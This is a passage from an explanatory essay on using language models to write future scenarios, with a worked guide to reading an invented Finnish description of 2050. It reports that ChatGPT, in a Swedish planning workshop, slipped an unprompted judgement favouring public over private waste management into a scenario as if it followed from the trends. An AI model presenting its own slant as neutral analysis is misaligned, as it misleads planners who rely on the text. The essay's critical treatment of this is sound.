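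Three of the six thought that the scenario they had helped create captured the future best. Each group had created one of the four scenarios, so people choosing at random would have picked their own a quarter of the time. The researchers take the result as a sign that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it, but if anything it hints at a bias. Six answers are too few to settle the question.

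One group specified that the public sector would manage most waste, and ChatGPT wrote in its scenario that this contributed to "more efficient and sustainable resource management". The other group specified that producers and private companies would manage it, and ChatGPT wrote that this led to "a lack of coordination and efficiency". Neither prompt had said which arrangement worked better. The second group had also chosen harder conditions, including volatile electricity prices, which could have made its whole scenario more negative. Even so, ChatGPT had put a judgement about public and private ownership into a planning document as if it were a consequence of the trends. Persson and colleagues report that ChatGPT presented some trends as positive that participants had considered negative, and that this started a discussion.

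### Narrower imagination or useful provocation

Critics of model-written futures would point to the sentence about private companies. In *The Politics of Homogeneity*, Peter argues that language models converge on a small set of ideas because of their developers' choices, whatever the developers intended. In Peter's view, the models present a dominant group's outlook to users everywhere as common sense, and they draw attention and investment towards a few futures that seem worth building while other possibilities go unnoticed. Persson and colleagues also object that a model recombines existing text and so projects the past into the future. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Science News that AI can make people's thoughts more alike as well as their words.

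Evidence supports the first half of this argument. The 108 descriptions of 2050 had much in common even though models from three companies wrote them, and thousands of stories for 236 countries shared one plot. The second half, that readers' own ideas about the future narrow as a result, is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by having people describe 2050 before and after reading a model's version, and measuring whether the later descriptions are more alike.

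Supporters accept that the models are slanted but still find their scenarios useful. Few small organisations can afford to have experts write scenarios, and a cheap model-written draft gives a group something to disagree with. If the model was trained on one country's text, its slant could even be the most valuable part. People rarely state the assumptions that everyone around them shares, and a model's story about 2050 makes those assumptions explicit when it reproduces them. A planner could then ask why every version has the same kind of family, or why nobody has moved abroad. These questions can be useful even if the scenario is completely wrong about 2050.

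The disagreement depends largely on whether readers recognise the assumptions in what they read. The managers in Borås did, because they knew the waste business and some of them disagreed with the text. But in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people were three times as likely to notice the slant when it went against their own views. Finns will share many of the assumptions in the output of a model trained on Finnish text, so they may be the least likely to notice them. A workshop that uses such a model to bring out national assumptions should include people from elsewhere, or at least from minorities within the country, and should compare the model's output with a second model's. The critics' worry is more realistic when a ministry asks an assistant for one scenario and circulates it without a comparison.

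### Reading a Finnish description of 2050

The following passage is an invented example, translated from Finnish:

> In 2050, Finland has fewer people than it had in 2025. Many small towns have closed their last school, and families wonder who will look after their parents. Finland still belongs to no military alliance. New nuclear plants keep electricity cheap, and remote workers have brought life back to the lakeside villages. Everyone deserves to grow old in the place where they were born.

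Writing down one's own expectations helps before reading a model-written future closely. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after putting his own thoughts on paper. The notes let the reader compare their expectations with the model's version, and make it easier to notice later if an idea came from the model.

A reader first needs to know which text the model learned from and how old it is. Suppose the developers took a foreign base model, continued its pretraining on Finnish web pages and forum posts from before 2022, and then turned it into an assistant. The age of the text explains the sentence about military alliances, since Finland joined NATO in 2023. A reader who didn't check the dates might think the model was predicting that Finland would leave NATO, or that most Finns wanted it to. The sources matter too, since one busy forum could supply half of the text.

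Next, the reader should ask whether the model has had post-training, because an assistant's cheerfulness can look like national optimism. If the developers have also released the base model, the reader can have both models continue the opening "In 2050, Finland" many times and compare the results. Suppose villages recover in 45% of the assistant's texts but only 4% of the base model's. The happy ending then probably comes from post-training and is weak evidence about Finns. If there is no base model to compare, the reader should not infer the country's mood from the text.

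One passage is also only one random draw. Suppose ten unusual ideas each appear in 3% of a model's texts, independently of one another. The share of texts with at least one of them is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

so about a quarter of all texts will contain something that the model hardly ever writes. The remedy is to generate several hundred texts, each in a new context and with a few different openings, and to count the subjects. This catches the mistake of treating an accident as a national preoccupation.

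A count alone can't show that a subject is particularly Finnish. The reader also needs a comparison with a second copy of the base model trained on Danish text, like the comparison between the Brazilian and Portuguese copies, and a current survey in which a representative sample of Finns say, in their own words, what they think will matter most in 2050. The figures below are invented.

| Subject | Texts from the Finnish copy | Texts from the Danish copy | Finnish adults who name it |
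|---|---|---|---|
| Care for ageing parents | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| Closure of small schools | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| Nuclear power | 13% | 2% | 14% |
| Cost of housing | 3% | 4% | 35% |

Care for parents comes up equally often in both copies. It may be a real concern in both countries, or both copies may have kept it from the foreign model they started from. Running that original model on the same openings would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a reader who saw only the Finnish texts would be wrong to call the subject distinctively Finnish.

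School closures do seem to come from the Finnish text, but far fewer adults name them than the 30% might suggest. Perhaps people in small towns write a lot about their schools, while people in Helsinki have no reason to. Readers can use the survey to detect this error, which arises because some people write more about a subject than others. The survey also shows that housing costs are a common worry, though the model almost never mentions them. The last column counts people and the others count texts, so the order of the subjects matters more than the exact differences.

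Asking a model to imagine survey results is not a good substitute for running a survey. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models received detailed information about each participant but still failed to reproduce the spread of participants' initial opinions. Some models came close to the opinions participants held after reading a round of comments, but only when the researchers had supplied the true initial opinions.

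Finally, the reader can go through the passage and mark each statement as a concern, a wish or a checkable prediction.

| Statement | Mark | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland has fewer people than in 2025 | Prediction | Read the statistics office's projection |
| Many small towns have closed their last school | Prediction, once "many" has a number | Look up pupil forecasts by municipality |
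| Families wonder who will look after their parents | Concern | Ask in a survey how many people share it |
| Finland belongs to no military alliance | Prediction based on old text | Set it aside |
| New nuclear plants keep electricity cheap | Prediction, once "cheap" has a price | Compare energy forecasts |
| Remote workers have revived the villages | Probably a wish | Test it with other openings |
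| Everyone deserves to grow old where they were born | Wish | Treat it as evidence of values in the text |

Grammar doesn't always distinguish a wish from an expectation. The statement about remote workers has the same form as the one about population, but it describes something many people would like to be true. Prompting the model with different openings can help. If village revivals are common after "The best thing that could happen by 2050 is" and rare after "By 2050, most villages will", the statement is closer to a wish than an expectation.

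This marking helps readers avoid the most tempting error, which is to treat how often a text mentions something as the chance that it will happen. AI forecasters can make the same mistake. One of the forecasting prompts in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes a reminder that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will come true. Even when a statement is marked as a prediction, its presence in the passage is no reason to believe it.

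Few readers can train a Danish copy of a model, and users of commercial assistants usually can't learn what text the model was trained on. They can ask the same question in a dozen new conversations, mark the statements and look for a recent survey. But without the training text or a comparison model, they should attribute any pattern they find only to that assistant, even when it answers in fluent Finnish.
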